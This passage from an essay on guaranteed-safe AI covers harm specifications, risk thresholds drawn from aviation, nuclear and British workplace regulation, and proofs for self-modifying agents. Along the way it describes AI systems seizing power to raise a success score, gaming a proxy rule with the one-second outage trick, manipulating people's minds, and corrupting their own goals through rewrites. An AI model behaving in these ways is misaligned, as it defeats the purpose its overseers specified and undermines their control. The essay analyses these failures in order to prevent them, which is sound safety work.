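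The causal definition and ARIA's formula differ in the original case. If any outage of more than ten minutes counts as harm, the household comes to harm whether the controller cuts off the district or does nothing, so this harm does not count under ARIA's formula. It counts under the causal definition because a third option would have been better. Inaction can also count as harm under the causal definition, whereas a controller that does nothing always passes under ARIA's formula.

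Neither definition deals well with trade-offs between people. Suppose the controller must cut off one of four districts to save the other three, and could choose any of them. Both conditions hold for a household in the district it cuts off, so a rule against ever causing harm would forbid a sensible decision. The developers could use one utility for the whole region, but they would then have to decide how much one household's outage counts against another's. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and acknowledge that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

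### Levels of specification

Harm to people is only one of the things a specification could cover. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | People judge the system's safety by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Instructions in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
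| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | A logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI systems assemble from parts, all of which people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that are hard to express |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

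A limit on the temperature of power lines would be Level 3. ARIA's harm formula would be Level 4 if a neural network decided who had come to harm, and perhaps Level 6 if experts wrote out the full definition by hand. The ranking doesn't take difficulty into account. Engineers routinely write Level 3 specifications for robots, drones and medical devices, while nobody knows how to write one at Level 7.

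At every level, Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. This excludes measures with no upper limit, such as "produce as much wealth as possible", because a system pursuing one could always gain something by acquiring more resources. A system that has fully satisfied its specification has no reason to continue.

A yes-or-no goal isn't enough to remove this incentive, as Dalrymple explained in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). A controller designed to maximise the probability that no district loses power could raise it from 99.99% to 99.999% by taking control of the gas network, and then a little more by taking control of the police. Dalrymple therefore wanted to cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that a higher probability adds nothing to the score. He also wanted the score to depend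 on the whole course of events, including the system's actions, because a score based only on the final state could justify any means of reaching it.

A cap removes the reward for seizing power, but the easiest plan to find might still involve doing so. To discourage such plans, Dalrymple added a penalty for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. But the system could reduce this divergence by forcing people to behave as predicted, so he had the world model treat human behaviour as largely unknown, in the Knightian sense. He argued that if people might do almost anything, the best way to limit the largest possible divergence is to leave them alone.

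Wei Dai, a commenter on the list, asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, and how a system could achieve anything under such a penalty when everything it does has unpredictable knock-on effects. This serious objection resembles the problem of the delayed train. The penalty must somehow distinguish requested changes and their harmless side effects from the changes it is meant to prevent.

### Ruling out only catastrophes

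Writing down human values is a long-standing problem in AI safety. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 24 research agendas that could address it. Dalrymple hoped to avoid most of the problem by specifying "the absence of a catastrophe" and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would give humanity time to work on the harder problem of specifying what it wants.

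Kolly and Segerie call the underlying assumption the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. They illustrate it with a concert, where you can protect someone's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Similarly, a short list of measurable limits might prevent a catastrophe without describing a good life.

Dalrymple's main candidate was a set of rules against crossing boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. He wanted to express them with Markov blankets, a mathematical way of describing a boundary through which all influence between the inside and the outside must pass. Violence and infectious disease cross a person's boundary from outside, so the rules could cover them. Cancer develops inside, and Dalrymple accepted that the rules probably couldn't be used to prevent it. The rules would therefore aim to keep humanity alive, not to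 prevent every death.

Even this is hard to specify because, according to Dalrymple's list, it is difficult to connect concepts such as "catastrophe" with the physical processes that an AI system can affect. He hoped that AI systems of roughly human ability would do much of the work of formalising scientific models, from quantum chemistry to the atmosphere, and the links between them.

#### Bad outcomes that the specification allows

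In a forum discussion in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Joe Collman doubted that avoiding specified catastrophes would be enough. He thought most ways of meeting the specification might be highly undesirable, even with a limit of one catastrophic event per millennium. For example, rules against violence and disease would permit a future in which everyone is safe but poor and nobody can change anything.

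Dalrymple thought it more likely that the system would do nothing, because no useful plan would pass. But he expected that developers could specify some valuable tasks without causing this. His example was robots that install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI. In another reply, he said the specification should also guarantee a minimum of good things, such as access to resources.

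They also discussed the worry that a system might lock the world into one narrow course because it is the least harmful. One remedy is to penalise plans that fix more facts about the future than the specification requires. Collman called this a "two-edged sword" because any specification will leave out many things that people want to remain likely. For example, the penalty could count against a plan that ensures schools stay open.

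#### Harm after the time limit

Dalrymple also wanted each system to have a timer that would shut it down after a fixed period, when people would decide what to do next. Collman pointed out that the guarantee wouldn't cover anything that happened after the time limit. A grid controller with a one-year limit could postpone all maintenance, keep the power on for twelve months and leave a grid that fails in the thirteenth.

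In the list, Dalrymple argues that the timer lets people change course regularly, as long as the specification keeps most of them "physically and mentally intact". Kolly and Segerie describe the aim as finding rules that are safe for a few weeks, until someone has a better solution, and warn that relying on them for decades could be risky. This is reasonable for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but not for damage that is already irreversible when the timer runs out. The developers could add requirements for the final state, such as up-to-date maintenance, but they would then have to know what people will need later. The more requirements they add, the closer they get to the full account of human values they were trying to avoid.

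#### Influence on people's minds

Wei Dai described a catastrophe that seems especially hard to specify, in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". An AI system could persuade people of things that are wrong by their own values. Wei Dai argued that developers could detect this only if they had already specified human values or worked out what counts as good philosophical reasoning. Boundary rules don't seem to help, because honest and manipulative arguments reach people through the same senses.

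Dalrymple replied that his plan avoids the accidental version of this problem. A superintelligent system could give people only one kind of argument, a proof that a proposed controller satisfies the specification in the world model. People would already have debated what the specification should include, with help only from AI systems that are no smarter than humans. And if the world model contains no detailed account of how people respond to language, the search for a controller can't rely on persuading them. But if someone deliberately added such an account, the resulting controller would probably try to persuade people. Dalrymple treated this as misuse, which he hoped to prevent through monitoring and limits on computing power.

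In the discussion with Collman, he accepted that until researchers solve the full problem of aligning AI with human values, systems with roughly human-level intelligence or above should influence people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. He concluded that researchers must solve the full problem before they can make general-purpose chatbots at that level safe. Collman replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, and that this was not the assurance he expected from something called "Guaranteed safe".

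The hypothesis therefore seems most plausible for systems that have a narrow physical task and communicate little with people, such as a grid controller. It provides no way to certify the most capable chatbots, whose harms and benefits come mainly through words.

### Gaps between the rule and its purpose

Even a narrow task needs a rule that matches its purpose. Suppose the specification is that no district may lose power for more than ten minutes at a time. A controller could meet it while cutting off a district for nine minutes, restoring its power for one second, and then cutting it off again, all day long.

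The rule is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people want. It works well for ordinary controllers because none of them restore power for one second at a time, so long outages and unhappy customers go together. A powerful search considers many more designs. If the developers also reward low running costs, the one-second trick may beat every design that doesn't use it, because it saves the expense of running reserve stations. The more extensively the search looks for the cheapest controller that passes, the more likely it is to find one that satisfies the rule without giving people what they want. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

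A proof offers no protection here, because this controller does obey the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are good at optimising or planning. A neural network that recognises harm, as at Level 4, is also a proxy, so the search could favour controllers that cause harmful situations the network classifies as harmless.

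If developers learn the specification from human behaviour instead of writing it, even unlimited data will often fit several goals. If every past emergency that threatened the hospital also threatened the steelworks, records of the operators' actions can't show which one the operators were trying to protect. The learned specification is also usually a neural network that people can't read, so they can't easily check which goal it encodes.

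A more cautious approach is to write a rule stricter than necessary. For example, if no line ever carries more than half its rated load, the lines won't overheat. But the grid may then be unable to meet demand in winter. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts can also help. Nobody can write a formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

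Several proposals aim to find gaps in a specification before a controller can exploit them. Kolly and Segerie describe language models that look for extreme situations where a system meets the specification but people are unhappy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ on whether an outcome is acceptable. For example, a daily limit on total outage would forbid the one-second trick that the ten-minute rule allows, and anyone who saw that case would know which rule was better. In his list, Dalrymple wanted people to judge simulated outcomes only as a way to discover missing rules. If developers trained the controller directly on those judgements, it could learn to produce outcomes that merely look good.

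### From intentions to formal statements

These methods still require people to notice that something is wrong. As AI gets better at finding proofs, this becomes a larger share of the remaining work. Ammann made this point in the 2026 thesis, writing that trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In the title of a March 2026 paper on her reading list, S. K. Lahiri calls intent formalisation, or turning what people mean into formal statements, "a grand challenge for reliable coding".

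Ammann's programme is funding tools to help people move between informal goals and formal statements, including when the relevant knowledge is tacit or spread across several groups. The tools should also show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The thesis describes these as capabilities the programme wants developed, and gives no measurements of how often a formal statement captures what its author meant.

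People's intentions may also differ. A household with a dialysis machine and a factory owner who wants cheap electricity will disagree about how much to spend on preventing outages. Ammann wants groups of stakeholders to deliberate over specifications and acceptable risks, and is interested in mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences.

Dalrymple proposed such a method in his 2023 list. Each party would submit its own specification and world model, and a program would look for a Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback. His fallback was a lottery in which one person, picked at random, decides everything. A commenter objected that this would give a few fanatics enormous influence. If they would use a powerful AI to torture everyone they consider a heretic, everyone else would make large concessions to avoid the lottery.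 Using the present situation as the fallback would remove that threat but favour people who are already well off.

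## From one decision to a whole deployment

A risk threshold of one in ten thousand means little without a unit. A grid controller that issues an order every five seconds makes about 6.3 million decisions a year. Here is what the same threshold would permit in different units, if failures are independent and equally likely each time:

| One failure in 10,000 per | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
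|---|---|---|
| Decision | 631 | Almost 100% |
| Hour | 0.88 | 58% |
| Year | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 20-year lifetime | 0.000005 | 0.0005% |

Published failure rates use different units. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss failures per million miles for cars, per decade for bridges and per year for accidents in general. To convert between them, we need to know how much the system runs. A car that fails once in a million miles and drives 10,000 miles a year has about a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a company with 1,000 such cars should expect ten failures that year.

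Risk per person may not show how failures are distributed. If each of two million households has a one-in-10,000 chance of a long outage each year, an average of 200 households will have one each year. That could mean a few streets losing power every year, or the whole region losing power once in 10,000 years.

ARIA's formula limits the risk over a whole trajectory, so its ε already covers everything up to the time horizon. But some methods for meeting it, including Bengio and colleagues' guardrail and the black-box simplex architecture, work on one action at a time. Anyone using these methods has to work out what a limit on the risk of each action implies for the whole deployment.

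### The union bound

The simplest method is to add the risks. Let Fᵢ be the event that decision i causes a failure, and let N be the total number of failures in n decisions. Whenever something fails, N is at least 1, so the chance of at least one failure can't be greater than the expected value of N. That expected value is the sum of the individual probabilities, which gives the union bound:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(Fₙ)

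Keeping the risk of each decision below ε/n therefore keeps the total risk below ε. This holds even when failures aren't independent, because expected values add up even if one failure makes another more likely. For the grid controller, dividing a limit of one in 10,000 per year equally among decisions gives a limit of about one in 63 billion for each. The developers could also divide it unequally, allowing more risk during storms and less on calm nights.

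Proving that the failures are independent would barely relax this requirement. With independent failures at that rate, the exact risk for the year is 0.0099995% instead of 0.01%. The union bound is far too pessimistic only when failures coincide. For example, if one hidden fault would ruin either every decision or none, the risk for the year equals the risk for a single decision.

### A world model that may fail at any step

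In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the world model is right at each step, instead of adding the probabilities that it is wrong. They suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and that a proof shows the system meets its specification relative to that model. They write that we should then believe the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ.

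With ε at one in 10,000, the bound falls quickly:

| Steps | Duration at one step every five seconds | (1−ε)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 minutes | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 83 minutes | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 14 hours | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 6 days | 0.005% |

These are lower limits, and the true chance of success may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. But a developer who wants to promise a 99.99% chance of success over 10,000 steps this way needs a model with about a one in 100 million chance of error per step.

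The footnote doesn't specify that the limit on each step has to be conditional on earlier success, but the formula requires it. Let Sᵢ mean that the model is right at step i. Then:

P(right at every step) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ given S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

If every factor is at least 1−ε, the product is at least (1−ε)ⁿ. Suppose instead that the model is certain to fail at exactly one of 10,000 steps, equally likely to be any of them. Seen from the start, the chance of an error at any given step is one in 10,000. But the chance of getting through all the steps is zero, not the 37% that (1−ε)ⁿ gives for ε = 1/10,000. The formula doesn't apply because the last step is certain to fail after 9,999 successes, so its conditional chance of error is above ε. The union bound needs only the probabilities as seen from the start, and it correctly gives no assurance here, because 10,000 × 1/10,000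 is 1.

Conditional limits are harder to justify because they have to cover the circumstances that a long run of success creates. By the ten-thousandth step, the equipment is older and people may have come to rely on the controller.

### Why copies fail together

Engineers often reduce risk by adding a second component that also has to fail before anything bad happens. If each of two components fails at most once in n uses and the failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car could detect objects with several kinds of sensor, or that developers could use several different models to spot malicious inputs.

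Two copies of the same model give much less protection. Suppose both have to approve an order before the grid carries it out. Let r(x) be the chance that one copy wrongly approves a dangerous order x. If the copies draw separate random numbers, then for a given order their mistakes are independent, and both make the mistake with probability r(x)². Averaged over all dangerous orders, the chance that both fail is:

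average of r(x)² = (average of r(x))² + variance of r(x)

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. If r(x) is 0.1% for every dangerous order, the variance is zero and both copies fail together on one dangerous order in a million. But if both copies always approve the same one dangerous order in 1,000 and never approve the others, they fail together on one in 1,000, and the second copy doesn't reduce the failure rate.

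Real copies are probably closer to the second case. They have the same weights, so if training left one with a blind spot, the others have it too. Running them on separate computers doesn't change this. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes a deterministic program that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Neither program can affect the other, but both will make the same move.

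Even different models may miss the same orders. Suppose each model misses 1% of dangerous orders, and all of them miss the same 0.2% of dangerous orders because they learned from similar data. If the remaining misses are independent, two models both miss about 0.21%, roughly 20 times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying their rates. Adding a third model lowers this only to 0.20%. If we know nothing about how the failures are related, we can guarantee only that the joint failure rate is no higher than the smaller of the two individual rates, so a second component improves the bound only if it fails less often than the first.

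Shared flaws also make accidents larger. A town that loses power can borrow electricity and repair crews from its neighbours, but not if they all use the same controller and lose power at the same time. An attacker who finds an input that defeats one copy can use it against the rest.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The longest chains of dependent decisions appear in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents. An AI system might improve its own code thousands of times, with each version choosing the next. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, considered how such a system could keep its original goals.

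He was replying to the objection that safe AI is impossible because a capable system could remove any constraint from its code. He argued that being able to change its goals doesn't give a system a motive to do so. For example, he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. A system could still change its goals by accident. If each rewrite of its code has a 1% chance of corrupting the goals, given that all the earlier ones preserved them, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is about 0.004%. To keep the total risk over those 1,000 rewrites to 1%, the chance per rewrite has to be about one in 100,000.

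A mistake of this kind is worse than a single bad order to a power station, because later versions inherit it. A version with corrupted goals would also judge its successor, so there is little reason to expect the process to correct itself.

Yudkowsky thought formal proof might make the risk per rewrite small enough. Chip designers use machine-checked proofs because chips are hard to fix after manufacture. In his view, such a proof is equally reliable whether it has ten steps or ten billion. This is nearly right. A computer could make a hardware error while checking a very long proof, but it can check the proof again. A bug in the checker or a false assumption is a bigger worry, and it could affect every rewrite at once.

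#### Löb's theorem

It is harder to prove something about a successor than about a chip. If an agent could predict in detail what its successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (MIRI, 2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent therefore has to reason abstractly about a smarter successor. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with checking an artificial general who runs an entire war.

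Suppose the agent acts only when it has a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. Its goal is to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The natural argument for the successor's safety is that it will have proved in T that each of its actions is safe, and whatever T proves is true.

The last step runs into Löb's theorem. For any theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic and any statement S, the theorem says:

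If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

Let S be "it is safe to switch off both northern lines", and suppose S is false. If T could prove that its own proofs are always right, it could prove that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove S, even though S is false. So a trustworthy theory can't prove that its own proofs are always right, and the agent can't complete the argument for its successor.

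The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a forum post, explains that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker ones. But then each generation has less mathematics to work with than its parent. *Working through a small tiling result* shows the problem with a toy program that counts as good if it takes a chocolate and accepts only good successors. The first version can't accept even an exact copy of itself, but the post restores self-trust with a small change.

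Agents that trust their successors too easily have the opposite problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to press a button at some point. Today's version waits because it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

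Researchers have found ways around both problems in idealised models. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes two constructions that avoid both, but says people don't regard them as definitive. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results apply only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. That restriction may matter less here, since ARIA's guarantee also sets a threshold. *Vingean Reflection* says real agents probably won't base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but argues that formal proof is the best available model of abstract reasoning.

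ARIA's design avoids much of the difficulty by keeping the proof checker outside the system. The people who run the checker already trust its theory, so the theory doesn't have to prove itself sound. Each new version of the controller needs a certificate that the same checker accepts. Löb's theorem becomes a problem again if the system is allowed to replace the checker, or if the certificate has to show that the new version's own proofs are reliable.

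#### Statistical tests for rewrites

A system could also test statistically whether each rewrite scores higher than the old version, instead of proving the rewrite correct, as in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The k-th test has a probability of at most αₖ of wrongly accepting a version that is no better, whatever happened in earlier tests. By the union bound, the chance of ever making this mistake is at most the sum of all the αₖ.

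The sum can stay small even if the rewrites never end. One of their schedules is αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the terms cancel in pairs and the infinite sum is exactly δ. With δ at 5%, the first test may err with probability 2.5% and the hundredth with probability about 0.0005%.

The later tests need more data, but the requirement grows slowly. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 9,500 comparisons are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of accepting a version that is better by five percentage points. The hundredth test needs about 20,000 and the ten-thousandth about 30,000. Accepting changes on too little evidence can let in bad ones. In one of their simulations, a system that adopted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of its 40-round runs.

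*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method that limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update, because limiting that chance can block many good updates. In tests with two language models on three benchmarks, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were inferior when every update with a higher validation score was accepted. The method reduced this to 2.78%. That is a large improvement if an inferior update lowers accuracy slightly and the next one can make up for it, but about three bad updates in every 100 accepted is far too many if a single one could be catastrophic.

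Both methods also depend on the score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which the score the system can check rises every time while the true quality falls. It also proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof uses a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if it is rejected. A gate can still avoid every bad update by rejecting some good ones, so the result limits usefulness more than safety.

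### Fixed and unlimited horizons

The schedule for self-modification gives a guarantee for all time, which would be impossible if the risk per step stayed constant. Yudkowsky illustrated this with people who never age. They wouldn't be immortal, because they "would last only until the probabilities caught up" with them. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, such a person would have about a 37% chance of living 10,000 years and almost no chance of living a million.

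Let hₖ be the chance of a failure in year k, given that there was none before. The chance of never failing is:

(1−h₁) × (1−h₂) × (1−h₃) × …

If every hₖ is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total can never exceed 2%. But the sum can be infinite even if the risk approaches zero. This happens if the risk in year k is 1%/k, and the system will then eventually fail. However, the sum takes about 10⁴³ years to reach 1, so this failure has no practical importance. It is usually enough to consider a long fixed horizon.

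A bound for all time is possible in a few situations. In the simplest, each step is certain to preserve safety. Suppose that whenever a power line is below 80°C, the controller's next order will keep it below 80°C. If the line starts below that temperature, it stays there forever. This guarantee requires a world model with firm limits on demand and weather. If every step in the model has at least some fixed chance of an extreme surge, however small, the modeled line is certain to overheat eventually.

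The risk may also come from a fact that doesn't change. If there is a 10% chance that an ageing line sags dangerously at 90°C, running it at that temperature for a century can't raise the risk from this cause above 10%. Or the system may move steadily away from danger, so that the risk falls fast enough for a bound to hold for all time. Supermartingale certificates, which are proofs that track a measure of danger, can sometimes establish such a bound.

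Bengio and colleagues showed that, with high probability, the highest risk estimated by any model on their guardrail's list is never below the true risk. This bounds the risk of each action, but not the total risk across a deployment. If the guardrail allows actions with a risk of one in a million, and the system takes enough of them, the probability of at least one harmful outcome can approach 100%.

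Developers can reduce a statistical test's error rate by collecting more data, but they can't keep making a power grid's transformers more reliable every year. A fixed horizon is therefore the realistic choice for a grid, with a new certificate each time the old one expires. If each certificate allows a risk of one in 10,000 for one year, the total risk over a century is at most 1%. Keeping that total from growing without limit would require a stricter threshold at each renewal, and eventually the equipment couldn't meet it.

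## Justifying the risk threshold

The example limit so far has been one in ten thousand, which Dalrymple also used in his harm formula. Nothing in the mathematics makes that number a better choice than one in a hundred or one in a billion, so someone has to justify the choice of ε. They could point to a limit that society already accepts in another industry, calculate the risk at which a system's benefits just outweigh its dangers, or let the people at risk decide.

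### Limits from other industries

#### Aircraft

The best-known precedent is a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic aircraft failures, which appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each such condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

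An appendix traces the one-in-a-billion threshold to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, and concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

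The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is therefore a rough accident rate multiplied by a guess and divided by a convenient round number. Nobody derived it from how much risk passengers ought to accept. It also permits more catastrophes than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. A failure condition that just meets the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, but with 100 such conditions, we should expect nine catastrophes.

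A power grid runs for 8,760 hours a year, so the combined limit of one in ten million per hour would allow a yearly risk of about one in 1,100. That is roughly nine times the example threshold, and a grid serves millions of people instead of a few hundred.

The limit also covers only hazards whose frequency engineers can estimate, such as a pump wearing out. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment because too many factors affect an evacuation to determine the probability, and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. It discusses "development assurance" for mistakes in requirements and design, which means controlling how engineers develop a system. An AI controller's misjudgment of a storm seems more like a design mistake than a pump wearing out.

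Even pumps must do more than meet the numerical threshold. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also says that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

#### Nuclear reactors

The usual precedent from nuclear power is a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows how this figure fits with the regulator's other goals. Core damage can lead to harm, but the containment building may still keep the radioactive material inside. A separate guideline limits the chance of a large release to one in a million per reactor per year.

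Both numbers are meant to meet two health objectives. For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. If their yearly risk from other accidents were one in 2,000, for example, the limit for reactor accidents would be one in two million. For people within ten miles, the plant should add at most 0.1% to their cancer risk from all other causes.

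This method might be more useful for AI than the numbers themselves. A regulator could let a grid controller add at most 0.1% to the accident risk that its customers already face. But the method needs a record of similar harms, and no such record exists for human extinction.

The regulator's staff struggled for several years to define "large release", the event whose probability they were limiting. They found that, with the limit set at one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop in 1993.

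The NRC also left sabotage out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. For an AI system, the same exclusion would leave out attackers, a main reason for wanting a proof. The core-damage figure is a benchmark for judging regulations. In 1990, the Commission decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. If 400 reactors all just met the benchmark, one would suffer core damage every 25 years on average.

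#### Britain's tolerability limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these guidelines for a person's yearly risk of death:

| | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Members of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

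Risks between the two boundaries are tolerable only if whoever creates them makes them as low as is reasonably practicable. A company with a risk of one in 20,000 must therefore reduce it to one in 200,000 if it can do so cheaply. By the same reasoning, a developer who has proved a bound below ε should still adopt a safer controller if the extra cost is reasonable.

HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they came from the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for example, the average yearly risk of death from gas was about one in 1.5 million. HSE is also stricter about new risks. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents' risk would exceed one in 100,000, partly because refusing permission costs little compared with altering existing homes. An AI system that nobody yet depends on is more like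 proposed housing than existing homes. The guidelines are still in force, and HSE (2025) said it did not intend to change their principles when it republishes them.

These limits apply to each person's individual risk, so they can give strange results for a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction each year. Each person's risk would be on the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region, but the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people would be 8,000 a year. An annual extinction risk of one in 10,000 would just meet the upper limit for the public, with 800,000 expected deaths a year.

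### Societal risk curves

To deal with large accidents, regulators also limit the risk to society as a whole. A societal risk curve, or FN-curve, shows how often accidents kill N or more people, for each value of N. The tolerated frequency falls as N rises.

HSE proposed one point on such a curve: an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a political decision about the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the risks from the plants, and ministers had judged the risks just tolerable after improvements.

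To extend this point to other accident sizes, we have to choose how steeply the curve falls:

ε(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ

An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a is 1, and 100 times rarer if a is 2.

| Deaths, at least | Yearly limit if a = 1 | Yearly limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
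| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | about 1 in 10²⁰ |

The last row is not a serious limit for AI, since HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam. But the row shows that a precedent for 50 deaths gives almost no guidance on extinction, because the two slopes produce extinction limits that differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

A steeper curve is based on the view that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. In 1980, the committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety proposed a mild version of this weighting, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Used as an exponent, this coefficient makes an accident with 1,000 early deaths count as much as about 4,000 accidents with one early death each. One reason to accept such a weighting is that a large disaster can also destroy the hospitals and institutions that would help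 the survivors. An argument against it is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die at the same time.

Limits also differ between industries. A 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets the boundary of unacceptable risk at one in 100,000 a year for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people. Extending HSE's point with a = 1 would put the limit for accidents of that size at one in 10,000 a year.

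A guarantee that followed a curve would need a separate limit for each accident size:

For every C in I and every N: P(at least N deaths | AI system, C) ≤ ε(N)

Developers don't need to prove a separate bound for every accident size, because a bound on the probability of accidents with at least 100 deaths also covers those with 1,000 or more. They could prove bounds at a few sizes and make each bound strict enough for all sizes up to the next.

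A single threshold, like the one in Dalrymple's harm formula, is the same regardless of the number of victims. In a region of two million people, a threshold of one in 10,000 per year would allow a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, whereas even the gentler curve would limit that chance to one in 200 million.

### Weighing benefit against loss

Instead of relying on precedent, developers could calculate how much risk the benefits justify. Let b be the benefit of a system if no disaster happens, and let L be the loss if one does, both compared with never deploying the system. The expected gain is (1−ε)b and the expected loss is εL. They are equal when:

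ε = b/(b + L)

If L is much larger than b, this is approximately b/L.

Suppose a system would save a million lives a year, and the only possible disaster is human extinction. If we count extinction as 8 billion deaths, the break-even risk is one in 8,001 a year. The one-in-a-million extinction risk is far below that, because it means 8,000 expected deaths and the system saves a million lives.

But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and people disagree about how much that matters. Here is the break-even risk for the same system under different assumptions:

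| What counts as lost | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 1 in 8,000 |
| Those people and 8 trillion future lives | 1 in 8 million |
| 10¹⁶ lives in total | 1 in 10 billion |
| Something infinitely valuable | Zero |

If extinction is infinitely bad, the system's ordinary benefits stop mattering, and the best option is whichever has the lowest extinction risk, even if the difference is small. That option may be to deploy the system, because it might help prevent extinction from some other cause.

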